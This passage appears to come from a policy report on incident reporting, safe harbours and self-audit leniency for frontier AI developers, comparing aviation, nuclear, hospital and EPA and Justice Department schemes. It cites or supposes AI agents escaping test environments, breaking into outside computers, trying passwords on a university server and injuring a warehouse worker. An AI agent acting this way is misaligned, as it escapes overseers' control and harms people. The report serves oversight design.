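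The evidence is only two episodes, both described by people in the industry who wanted legal protection. Neither episode involved a new duty to report, yet both suggest that exposure and punishment did the harm to voluntary reporting that critics of mandates attribute to a legal duty to report.

Christensen also describes how the reports showed that private pilots were straying onto runways, mostly at one complicated airport, which led the authority to run a campaign about it in autumn 2002. Reported cases in private aviation rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell every year to 9 in 2006. The campaign may first have made pilots more willing to report and then made them more careful, so the rise in the first year did not necessarily mean that it had failed.

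The European Union adopted a similar model in 2003 and now covers both compulsory and voluntary reports in one regulation. Traficom's *Just culture*, guidance from Finland's transport agency, explains that an employer may not penalise its staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or gross negligence. This rule protects employees and contractors but doesn't give the airline immunity.

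### Nuclear power

In aviation the reporter is usually a person. At American nuclear plants it is the company, as it would be in AI.

The operator of a nuclear plant must send the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "licensee event report", normally within 60 days of discovering a reportable event, and must phone within hours about more urgent events. Reportable events include many in which nobody is hurt, such as a fault that could have disabled a safety system. The reports are public, and the NRC can penalise violations they reveal. The law therefore requires nuclear operators to report many near misses, which the state AI laws mostly don't require of AI developers.

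The nuclear industry also has a private reporting channel. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which they exchange accounts of equipment failures and mistakes. Teams that include staff from other plants visit each site, watch people work and rate the plant. INPO keeps the ratings from the public. Membership is voluntary, but every operator of an American nuclear plant belongs.

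Confidentiality was as contentious here as in Denmark. A campaign group sued to obtain reports that INPO had given the NRC on condition that they stay private. In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release such material. The court ruled this way even though, as the group pointed out, the NRC had the power to demand the reports. A ruling for the group could have had the same effect on INPO's reports as the 1997 disclosure had on Denmark's.

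US nuclear operators, which share information through INPO, are the best example of companies that keep sharing voluntarily under a strict legal duty to report. Plant safety improved a great deal after 1979, but the NRC tightened its rules over the same years, so it is harder to show that the sharing made plants safer. Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting also both failed to reveal a serious hazard at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The operator later accepted that its staff had given the NRC false information about the plant's condition.

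Nuclear plant owners also have unusual reasons to help one another. They rarely compete for the same customers, their insurers take an interest in INPO's ratings, and another accident anywhere could threaten every plant in the country. AI developers share this last concern to some extent, since one company's disaster could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete directly, and the Frontier Model Forum exchanges information but, unlike INPO, does not inspect its members.

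### Hospitals

Many American states require hospitals to report severe events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Congress added a voluntary channel with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and doctors can report errors and near misses to federally listed "patient safety organisations", which look for patterns across many providers. The act keeps material prepared for this purpose confidential and generally out of court.

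The privilege protects the analysis but not the underlying facts. A patient can still obtain her medical records and sue, and a hospital can't withhold a state-mandated report by also sending it to a patient safety organisation. Each time a state extends its list of reportable events, the privilege covers less information. A hospital that is unsure whether it must report an event may prefer to write less down. AI developers would face the same problem if a safe harbour covered only voluntary reports.

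The evidence from health care is less encouraging than that from aviation. Wei and Heim cite studies in which staff feared identification even when their reports were anonymous. They also cite research suggesting that such fears affect a hospital's internal reports when the government requires the hospital to pass on reports with names. If so, the organisation's duty to report makes its employees less candid with it, which is a form of crowding out. In another survey, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of litigation, though survey answers are a poor guide to behaviour.

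Besides fear, people may fail to report an incident because they don't think it needs reporting. Federal inspectors have found that hospital staff leave most harm to patients out of their hospitals' own incident systems, often for this reason. Neither immunity nor a fine would change that without training and a clearer definition of what to report.

### Whether the lessons transfer to AI

| Channel | Who reports | Compulsory? | Who is protected, and how |
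|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB accident reports | Aircraft operators | Yes | Nobody, but the NTSB can't impose penalties |
| ASRS | Individual aviation staff | No | The individual: no names, limited waiver of sanctions |
| ASAP | Airline employees | No | The employee, if the committee accepts the report |
| Denmark's 2001 law | Mostly individual licence holders | Yes | The individual: secrecy and immunity |
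| Licensee event reports | Nuclear plant operators | Yes | Nobody |
| INPO | Nuclear plant operators | No | The company: confidentiality |
| State hospital reports | Hospitals | Yes | Varies by state |
| Patient safety organisations | Hospitals and clinicians | No | The provider: privilege in court |

The two schemes reformers most often admire, the ASRS and Denmark's, mainly protect individuals. A pilot who reports a wrong turn may protect her career by doing so, and her employer can't stop her from reporting. The AI laws put the duty to report on companies, and a promise not to suspend an individual's licence gives a company no incentive to report.

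Wei and Heim's examples suggest that companies tend to report what the law demands. By one estimate they cite, manufacturers' compulsory reports make up 90 percent of the US drug regulator's main database of problems with medical products. In their example from data breaches, some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then failed to report breaches in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1 percent in states that closed this loophole.

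So companies treat a legal definition as the limit of what they have to disclose, which makes developers unlikely to report incidents that SB 53 leaves out unless they are asked to. This doesn't prove that legal duties crowd out voluntary reporting. The same companies might have reported nothing without a law, and state laws requiring reports to attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10 percent on average.

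#### A few companies that anyone could recognise

Removing names protects reporters in aviation because a captain who describes a hard landing could be any of thousands. But there are so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one a report came from. Omitting details such as the number of agents and the kind of target would hide the company better, but would also remove most of what other developers could learn.

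An AI scheme could instead take reports from individual engineers, as the ASRS does from pilots. There are thousands of AI engineers, and one could report a weak test environment that her managers had decided not to mention. But aviation unions help run the ASAP committees, and Wei and Heim point out that the AI industry has almost no unions. Most of an engineer's protection would therefore have to come from the law.

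#### The recipient as enforcer

In Europe and Illinois, incident reports go directly to the authority that enforces the rules. In California, they go to Cal OES, which may pass them on to the enforcing authority. In aviation, by contrast, NASA may not give the FAA anything that reveals a reporter's identity, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime, which its reporting scheme excludes.

Bommasani and colleagues saw a benefit in linking reporting systems more closely to regulators, and one of their principles is that existing regulators could act on the risks such a system uncovers. Wei and Heim find that systems meant both to teach lessons and to hold companies to account are rare, because the two purposes require opposite designs, and suggest that a government may need one system for each. Denmark is a partial exception. Its regulator received the reports itself, but the law stopped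 it from using them to punish, and that restriction may matter more than who receives the reports.

An AI reporting scheme that copied the ASRS's exclusion of crimes would discourage reports of the incidents that regulators most want to hear about. The exclusion is sensible for pilots because few honest mistakes in a cockpit are criminal. Breaking into somebody else's computer is a crime when a person does it on purpose, but the law is unsettled on how to treat a developer whose AI agent does it unprompted. The developer's lawyers would have to assume that a report of a break-in might go to prosecutors. An AI scheme would therefore have to exclude only crimes that people at the company intended.

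#### The railway that copied aviation

American railways show that the design alone isn't enough. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a confidential scheme for reporting near misses, modelled on ASRS and run by NASA. Only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

Railroads also have a legal duty to report accidents, but according to Wei and Heim, the companies that left the scheme complained about its usefulness rather than the duty. Their leaving is therefore weak evidence of crowding out. The FAA involved airlines and unions early in designing the ASRS, and pilots can see their reports lead to corrected charts and repainted taxiways. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be as willing as airlines to take part, since developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. A single refusal would also matter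 more. If one of five frontier developers stayed out, the scheme might lose reports of a fifth of all near misses, or more if that developer was the most accident-prone.

### How to recognise crowding out in AI

Voluntary reports may fall after a legal duty to report begins because some of them have become compulsory, so a fall alone doesn't show that the duty has crowded out voluntary reporting. Suppose developers volunteer 100 reports a year, 10 about serious incidents and 90 about near misses, and the law then requires them to report the serious ones. If they file 10 compulsory reports and 90 voluntary ones, voluntary reporting of near misses hasn't fallen. If they file 10 compulsory reports and 50 voluntary ones, and near misses are as common as before, something has discouraged 40 reports that the law didn't require, which would be the sign of crowding out.

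The number of reports is hard to interpret because it is difficult to know how common near misses are. Suppose developers had 1,000 near misses in the year before a duty took effect and reported 30 percent of them, or 300. The next year they run many more agents and have 3,000 near misses, but report only 15 percent, or 450. The number of reports has risen by half even though the share reported has halved, so a regulator that watched only the total would wrongly conclude that developers had become more candid.

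Researchers can measure what share of incidents get reported. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA's largely voluntary systems. For AI, an independent auditor could draw a random sample of near misses from a developer's logs and check how many the company had disclosed to anyone outside it. The auditor would have to do this both before and after a new reporting duty takes effect, using the same definition of a near miss.

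The duties that begin in New York and Illinois in January 2027 will be a poor test of whether voluntary reporting survives, because they cover nearly the same events that California already requires developers to report. A broader definition of a reportable incident would be a better test. If California followed its experts and added losses of control in which nobody is hurt, or Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, researchers could check whether developers still shared milder events that remained outside the duty, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. They would need to know how often developers had shared such events through the Frontier Model Forum or with outside evaluators before the change.

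Any study of the duty's effect on voluntary reporting would also have to rule out the effect of California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which has already given every developer a reason to say less. Comparing OpenAI with its competitors wouldn't separate the two effects, because legal action can also discourage people it doesn't target. The Dutch prosecution of three air traffic controllers seems to have stopped many of their colleagues from reporting. Comparing reporting channels might separate them. If developers are afraid of lawsuits, they would probably cut back most on reports that a court could obtain, and less on those that the law keeps confidential. If they have come to see the statute as the limit of what they owe anyone, they would probably cut back on both.

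## Whether self-audit programmes survive mandatory disclosure, and how enforcement affects them

A developer can report an incident only after it happens, but a self-audit can find faults before anybody gets hurt. It might reveal that someone switched off a monitoring tool, or that a former contractor can still access model weights. A law can require a company to search for faults, but the company's staff decide how thoroughly they look. American agencies have therefore tried offering leniency to companies that disclose what they find themselves.

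### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA, has made such an offer since the mid-1990s. Its civil penalties usually have two parts. One depends on the gravity of the violation, and the other takes back whatever the company gained by not complying. Under the Audit Policy, EPA waives the whole gravity part for a company that meets nine conditions:

1. The company found the violation through an environmental audit or a compliance management system.
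2. It did not find it through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law requires.
3. It told EPA in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if another law sets a shorter limit.
4. It found and disclosed the violation before a regulator would probably have identified it, whether through an investigation or from a third party's information.
5. It corrected the violation, in most cases within 60 days of discovery.
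6. It took steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. It had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years, and no pattern of them across its facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, presented no imminent and substantial danger, and did not break the terms of an order or consent agreement.
9. The company cooperates with EPA.

If a company meets every condition except systematic discovery, perhaps because an employee found the violation by chance, EPA still cuts the gravity-based part of the penalty by 75 percent. EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution of a company that discloses a crime and meets the applicable conditions.

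Suppose a factory saved $300,000 by putting off a new filter, and the gravity part of its penalty would be $500,000. If an inspector finds the violation, the factory pays $800,000. If the factory finds it in an audit and meets the other conditions, it pays at most $300,000, and if it finds the violation by accident, $425,000.

An AI regulator could waive a fine and still take back what a developer earned by postponing a repair until after a product release. This partly answers the objection that a safe harbour lets a company take an unacceptable risk, report it and keep the profit. For a popular model, a single month's profit could be far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million, but it would be hard to calculate because nobody knows exactly what the model would have earned if released a month later.

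The 21 days start when any employee or agent of the company has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. If an engineer reads an alarming log, the period therefore starts that day, even if the legal department doesn't hear about it for a month.

EPA has also promised since 1986 not to routinely request companies' audit reports to start investigations. Without that promise, a thorough audit would give inspectors a list of violations to prosecute.

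EPA's condition on repeated violations could matter a great deal for AI. A regulator that copied it might forgive the first few of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control but not the rest. That would end the reward for reporting just as a pattern was becoming visible.

EPA was still offering the policy in June 2026, and took most disclosures through an automated portal. In *Environmental Auditing and Penalty Mitigation under the Trump Administration*, D'Angelo and Green (2025) read the agency as leaning towards compliance assistance and self-disclosure rather than adversarial enforcement. EPA also offers special terms to new owners of a facility who want a "clean start". A new owner can look for old violations more freely than the people who committed them, and the same might be true of a company that buys an AI laboratory and reads its old test logs.

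### What counts as voluntary

EPA's second condition can exclude a violation even if the company reports it promptly and in full. A factory whose permit requires it to sample its waste water gets no credit for reporting a breach that the samples reveal, because it had to take the samples anyway.

The Department of Justice uses a different test for companies that report their own crimes. According to its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, last updated in July 2026, a single policy now covers all corporate crime except antitrust, which has its own leniency programme. The department will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, remedies it and cooperates fully, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still hand over its profits from the crime and compensate victims.

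Under the Department of Justice's corporate enforcement policy, a disclosure is voluntary only if the company makes it in good faith to the right part of the department, the department does not already know of the misconduct, and the company had "no preexisting obligation to disclose" it (Epstein Becker & Green, *The DOJ's New Corporate Enforcement Policy*). The company must also come forward reasonably promptly, and before any imminent threat of a government investigation (The Washington Times, 2026).

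EPA's condition is about how the company found the problem, while the Justice Department's is about whether the company already had to disclose it. EPA's policy also allows for violations that a company must report under another law, since its third condition refers to shorter deadlines set by law.

It is unclear which disclosure obligations rule out credit under the Justice Department's policy. Some lawyers think only an obligation to disclose to the department itself counts. On that reading, a developer required to report an incident to Cal OES could still earn full credit by also telling federal prosecutors, whom it has no duty to inform. If a duty to tell any authority counts, SB 53 would rule out full credit for every critical safety incident. A cautious developer would probably assume the second reading until the department said otherwise.

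Disclosures to regulatory agencies and state governments generally don't qualify for the Department of Justice's voluntary self-disclosure credit, although Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* notes that some may. Cal OES can pass incident reports to the federal government, so prosecutors might learn of an incident from California before the developer tells them, and the developer could then lose credit. A developer that wanted to protect itself would report to Cal OES and the Department of Justice on the same day.

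The policy has two provisions that soften this. If an employee tips off the government first, the company can still avoid prosecution, provided it reports within 120 days of receiving the employee's internal complaint. In what lawyers call "near miss" cases, a company that doesn't qualify for a declination can still get a non-prosecution agreement if it cooperates and remedies the misconduct, with a fine 50 to 75 percent below the low end of the sentencing guidelines' fine range. If that low end were $40 million, the company would pay $10 million to $20 million.

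#### How new duties reduce the credit available

Each new duty reduces what can earn leniency, but the two tests exclude different things. The table assumes the stricter reading of the Justice Department's rule. EPA has no power over AI developers, so its column shows what would happen if an AI regulator copied the Audit Policy.

| New duty on developers | Credit under EPA's test | Credit under the Justice Department's test |
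|---|---|---|
| Report certain incidents | Survives if the developer's own search found the incident | Lost for those incidents |
| Monitor agents | Lost for what the monitoring finds | Survives unless the developer also had to report |
| Hire a yearly auditor | Lost for what the audit finds | Survives unless the developer also had to report |

Suppose a developer finds 40 violations a year, 30 through its own searches and 10 through checks that the law requires. If the law then requires the checks that found 20 of those 30, a policy like EPA's would cover 10 violations instead of 30, even though the developer's practices had not changed.

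SB 53 creates a less obvious version of this problem. A large developer must follow its published safety framework, so if the framework promises a weekly review of agent logs, the law arguably requires that review. If a regulator copied EPA's rule, the developer would get no credit for what the review found. This would give developers a reason to promise less, since a competitor that ran the same review without publicly promising it would get full credit.

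A mandate to search makes a company look for problems even if leniency doesn't interest it. But a company that searches beyond the mandate may not know which of those searches a regulator will later call compulsory and refuse to credit. An AI regulator could avoid this uncertainty by giving credit for anything found under a commitment the developer chose to make, and withholding credit only where a statute itself prescribes the check.

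### What companies choose to disclose

Roughly 28,000 facilities used EPA's Audit Policy between 1995 and 2020, or more than 1,000 a year, according to the EPA count cited in Goldberg Segalla's *Changes in EPA Audit Policy Q&A Promotes Voluntary Self-Disclosure*.

Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) found these figures less impressive than EPA did. Their paper, *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared violations disclosed under the policy with those EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-audited violation was relatively minor. It was more likely than those EPA found to concern a missing or faulty report and less likely to concern emissions.

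This was still broadly true in 2018. Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018) reports about 545 disclosures a year through the online portal, more than half of them under one emergency planning law that requires companies to tell the authorities which hazardous chemicals they keep. A missing form can matter if the building catches fire, but a reporting violation is usually easier to find and cheaper to fix than an illegal discharge.

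Disclosures had risen by 75 percent since the portal opened in 2015. The portal made routine disclosures quicker to file, so the increase may have little to do with companies becoming more candid.

Companies may have disclosed mostly paperwork violations because they held back their worst ones, but EPA's own conditions would also produce this pattern. The policy excludes violations that cause serious harm and those found through required monitoring, which the law is more likely to impose on a large smokestack than on record-keeping. Even a company that wanted to disclose everything might find that mostly paperwork violations qualified.

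An AI scheme with the same conditions could easily end up the same way, receiving mostly disclosures of late summaries and outdated frameworks. If a regulator wanted to hear about agents that nearly escaped, it would have to make sure those disclosures qualified under the scheme.

### Whether inspections prompt self-reports

Jodi Short, a law professor, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School built a dataset on companies' use of the Audit Policy to see what makes them disclose. In their 2008 results, facilities were more likely to report themselves if EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if it had singled them out in a narrowly targeted initiative. Larger facilities also disclosed more.

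In these initiatives, EPA typically invited a group of companies to audit themselves and disclose what they found, and warned that closer scrutiny would follow. The AI Office could similarly give developers 60 days to search their logs for agents that had reached outside computers without permission, offer leniency for anything they reported, and then evaluate a few of the developers itself.

The simplest explanation for the result is fear of discovery, as the economic theory of self-reporting would predict. But EPA doesn't choose facilities to inspect at random. If it inspects the plants most likely to break the law, those plants will also have more violations to disclose, so inspections and disclosures would be correlated even if no manager feared an inspector. An inspection may also teach a company what the rules are.

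However, one comparison of companies found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions increased their use of the Audit Policy, but did find that large companies used it more, mainly for violations of reporting requirements. Some evidence suggests that companies in heavily inspected industries and regions were more likely to report their own violations of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, than to be caught. Perhaps a company pays more attention to how often inspectors visit plants like its own than to one past visit. Because the results conflict, a government shouldn't count on a few more inspections to produce many more self-reports.

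#### Immunity and privilege

State environmental audit laws provide a rough test of which protections encourage disclosure. Many American states passed these laws from 1993 onwards to encourage audits. Colorado was among the first, after its case against Coors. Some of the laws grant immunity, which removes or reduces penalties for violations a company discloses. Others grant an audit privilege, which lets a company keep its audit report out of court and often away from regulators. Some states grant both.

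Short and Toffel found some evidence that immunity encouraged facilities to disclose, and no evidence that privilege did. This makes sense, because a company has to come forward to get immunity but can benefit from privilege without disclosing anything. Privilege may still encourage companies to audit. A company could find a leak, repair it quietly and never appear in the disclosure data. The public would be better off, but the regulator would not learn anything that could help other plants.

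The EPA has long opposed audit privileges because it fears they would hide evidence of wrongdoing. It pressed several states to narrow their privilege laws before it would let them run federal environmental programmes.

It is uncertain whether audit policies also improve compliance. There is evidence that both EPA's policy and state policies improved compliance at hazardous waste facilities. The evidence on audits themselves is more mixed and varies with the rules studied and with whether researchers measure compliance soon after an audit or years later.

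If the aim is to get AI developers to report, the comparison between states suggests that waiving fines works better than only keeping the report out of evidence. The support for this is weak because the states may have differed in other ways.

### Surveillance and threats

A company that discloses under the Audit Policy also commits to policing its own operations. Short and Toffel's 2010 study looked at whether industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept such commitments between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to do so if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or if they had poor compliance records.

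So companies may disclose under pressure without changing much afterwards. In Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, the law professor James Salzman says that senior managers are more likely to support self-policing if the idea arises inside the company than if it comes "at gunpoint". But he doesn't conclude that regulators should give up sanctions, since a lot of data suggest that big penalties improve compliance. Short thinks activists can add to the surveillance that companies worry about.

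Bardach and Kagan made a stronger argument against threats in their 1982 book *Going by the Book*. They described inspectors who strictly enforced every rule, even where a violation endangered nobody. Managers who thought they were acting responsibly came to resent this. They contested citations, did only what the rules demanded and stopped telling inspectors about problems. Bardach and Kagan thought a good inspector would overlook small violations in return for serious work on large hazards.

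Bardach and Kagan's book draws on interviews and observation, so it is better evidence of how legalistic enforcement can damage cooperation than of how often it does. It also fits the Clean Air Act results better than one might expect. Those results favour close surveillance over explicit threats, and they did not object to close surveillance, which still allows inspectors to be reasonable about what they find.

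AI regulators currently have more ways to threaten developers than to monitor them. California can sue, but Cal OES staff don't visit laboratories. OpenAI might promise better testing to settle the suit against it, but it would be making that commitment under an explicit threat. If developers behave like the facilities in the study, California will probably have to check whether OpenAI keeps its promise. Embedded evaluators could do some of this checking, and they would be useful even at companies that nobody has threatened.

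The comparison with factories is limited because the study covers facilities under a mature law with decades of inspections behind it. A plant manager in 1998 knew roughly what an EPA inspector would look for, but nobody at an AI laboratory yet has a similar idea of what regulators will check.

### Whether self-reporters should face fewer inspections

The EPA gains more from the Audit Policy if it can treat a disclosure as a sign that a company monitors itself, and send its inspectors elsewhere. Toffel and Short (2008) describe this as a signalling problem in their working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. A regulator can't see how well a company monitors itself, so it has to rely on something the company does as a signal. The signal works only if faking it isn't worthwhile for a badly run company.

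Companies that join voluntary programmes often send a weak signal, because many programmes require almost nothing of them. Toffel and Short cite a congressional letter about the EPA's Performance Track programme, which gave members motivational posters, flags and vehicle signs regardless of their results. Disclosing a violation under the EPA's Audit Policy is a more convincing signal, because the company has to admit that it broke the law.

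The more a safe harbour shields companies from the consequences of disclosure, the less a regulator can infer about a company from the fact that it disclosed. The company's report would still describe the hazard accurately, but it wouldn't be a good reason to stop inspecting the company.

In the working paper, facilities that committed to self-police later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. However, both effects were clear only among facilities that already had clean records.

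The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011), also found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed. These companies improved their compliance and environmental performance, and Toffel and Short conclude that the lighter treatment seems to have been warranted.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from self-policing. Suppose 40 of 100 factories have just hired a capable environmental manager who will cut accidents from ten a year to six whatever EPA does. If those 40 managers are also the ones inclined to disclose, accidents will fall by 40 percent at the factories that disclose and stay the same at the others, even though disclosure made no difference. Researchers can compare factories with similar records, but the records don't show a new manager's enthusiasm. This problem matters more to a regulator deciding whether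 to subsidise audits than to one deciding where to send inspectors, who only needs to know that disclosure goes along with good management.

Evidence from hazardous waste regulation differs somewhat. Facilities that policed themselves were also less likely to be inspected later, but those with poor records benefited more than those with good records. Facilities that inspectors visited often were also more likely to disclose violations. A badly run plant might therefore admit to a few small violations to keep inspectors away from larger ones. The contrast might arise partly because the two sets of results concern different laws and because a plant with a poor record has more inspections to avoid.

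An AI regulator should look at a developer's past conduct before rewarding a disclosure with less scrutiny. That will be hard for several years, because no frontier developer has a long compliance record.

#### OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) goes further than EPA. Its Voluntary Protection Programs exempt workplaces with comprehensive safety management and low injury rates from routine inspections. OSHA still inspects after a death or a complaint.

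The Government Accountability Office reviewed OSHA's scheme in 2009, after the number of participating sites had more than doubled in five years to over 2,000. It found that OSHA's controls did not ensure that only qualified sites took part. OSHA's files contained no record that anyone had reconsidered whether sites where workers had died still belonged in the scheme. OSHA had also not assessed whether the scheme worked. The Labor Department's inspector general raised similar concerns in 2013.

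A second weakness is that the employer counts the injuries. A site with 200 workers and six recordable injuries in a year has a rate of 3 per 100, which is worse than an industry average of 2.5. If a supervisor persuades two of the injured workers not to report, the recorded rate falls to 2 and the site looks better than average.

The AI Office could create the same incentive to record fewer incidents if it gave "increased trust" to developers that report few of them. It would be safer to base trust on a measure that doesn't reward underreporting, such as how completely a developer's reports match its logs.

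### Three findings at an AI developer

California has not copied the EPA's Audit Policy, but suppose it had, and that a large developer there made three discoveries in the same month.

In the first case, the developer's automatic alarms show during an internal test that an agent has got out of its test environment and changed the settings of a warehouse's robots, one of which has broken a worker's arm. This is a loss of control that caused bodily injury, so SB 53 requires a report within 15 days. A policy copied from EPA's would probably give no credit, because it excludes violations that result in serious actual harm. Federal prosecutors might not consider this a crime, since nobody at the company intended the break-in. If they did, the developer could lose full credit because it already had to report the incident to California. It might then still get the 50 to 75 percent discount.

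The second discovery is a near miss. An agent tries a list of common passwords on a university's server and doesn't get in. No law requires a report. But the weekly log review that caught the attempt also shows that the team left out a network filter promised in the company's safety framework, which violates SB 53. If the framework also promises the weekly review, the developer found the missing filter through a check that the law arguably requires, so it gets no credit. If an engineer had instead found the problem while reading the logs out of curiosity, the developer would get 75 percent off the penalty.

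For the third finding, the developer reviews two years of old access records, which neither a statute nor its framework requires. It discovers that staff downloaded model weights 14 times with one manager's approval, although the framework requires two. Nothing was stolen. The developer would receive the full waiver if it reported the finding within 21 days, fixed the approval system and met the other conditions. The Justice Department's policy would apply only if someone had committed a crime, for example by knowingly telling a federal agency that every download had two approvals. In that case, the developer could still qualify for full credit because it had no duty to disclose.

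| Finding | Must the developer report it? | Credit under a copy of EPA's policy | Credit from the Justice Department, if there was a crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent injures a worker | Yes, within 15 days | Probably none | Full credit doubtful; 50 to 75 percent off possible |
| Failed password attack reveals a missing filter | No | None if the framework promised the review; 75 percent if found by chance | Full credit possible |
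| Old records show missing approvals | No | 100 percent | Full credit possible |

The third discovery receives the most generous treatment, although a regulator would probably learn more about how agents behave from the second. A legislature that wanted to hear about password attacks should treat the second at least as generously.

The third could also lose its credit over time. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor every year. If the auditor was due to review the same access records the following month, a regulator could argue that the developer had only found the violation shortly before the auditor would have. EPA's fourth condition raises this question whenever someone else would probably have found the violation soon.

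### What data would show the effect of enforcement

Researchers could learn a good deal about the effect of enforcement if they knew who found each fault first. The share of known faults that a developer reports isn't enough by itself, because a developer can raise that share by looking for fewer faults.

Suppose a developer finds 40 faults in a year and reports 20 of them, while outsiders such as victims and journalists find another 5. Then the state fines a competitor. The following year could go in either of these ways:

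| | Before the fine | Developer becomes more candid | Developer looks less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults the developer finds | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Faults it reports | 20 | 30 | 18 |
| Share of its findings reported | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Faults outsiders find first | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The last column describes the worst outcome, despite having the highest share of findings reported, because the developer finds fewer faults and outsiders find more before it does. A regulator would also want to know how many hours the developer spent on audits and how much its agents ran, since halving its testing would be an innocent reason for finding fewer faults.

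The severity of self-reported faults matters as well as their number. If a lawsuit doubled the number of self-reports but all the new ones concerned late paperwork, enforcement would have made developers more careful about filing and perhaps nothing else. An outside reviewer could grade the severity of each fault without knowing whether the developer had reported it, then compare the reported and unreported faults.

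The best test of how inspections affect self-reporting would be to choose at random which developers to inspect, because regulators normally inspect the companies they already worry about. With so few developers, one round would prove little. If the AI Office picked two developers out of five at random, there would be ten possible pairs, so the inspected pair would show the largest rise in self-reports one time in ten by luck alone. Three independent rounds would all give that result by luck only one time in 1,000. But the rounds might not be independent, because an inspection in the first could still affect a developer's conduct in the third, and its competitors would hear about it too.

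Researchers could learn more by comparing teams within a company. A developer might run dozens of test environments, and a regulator could announce that it would examine a random half of them. If teams that expected an examination began to report more faults to the regulator than the others did, without having more faults in their logs, the prospect of examination would have increased reporting. If they began to record fewer faults while outsiders found more, that prospect would have discouraged them from looking for faults.

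All of this depends on the developer keeping its logs and audit notes. SB 53 has no rule like LawAI's proposed five-year preservation period, so a fall in recorded faults after a lawsuit could also mean that engineers had stopped writing them down.
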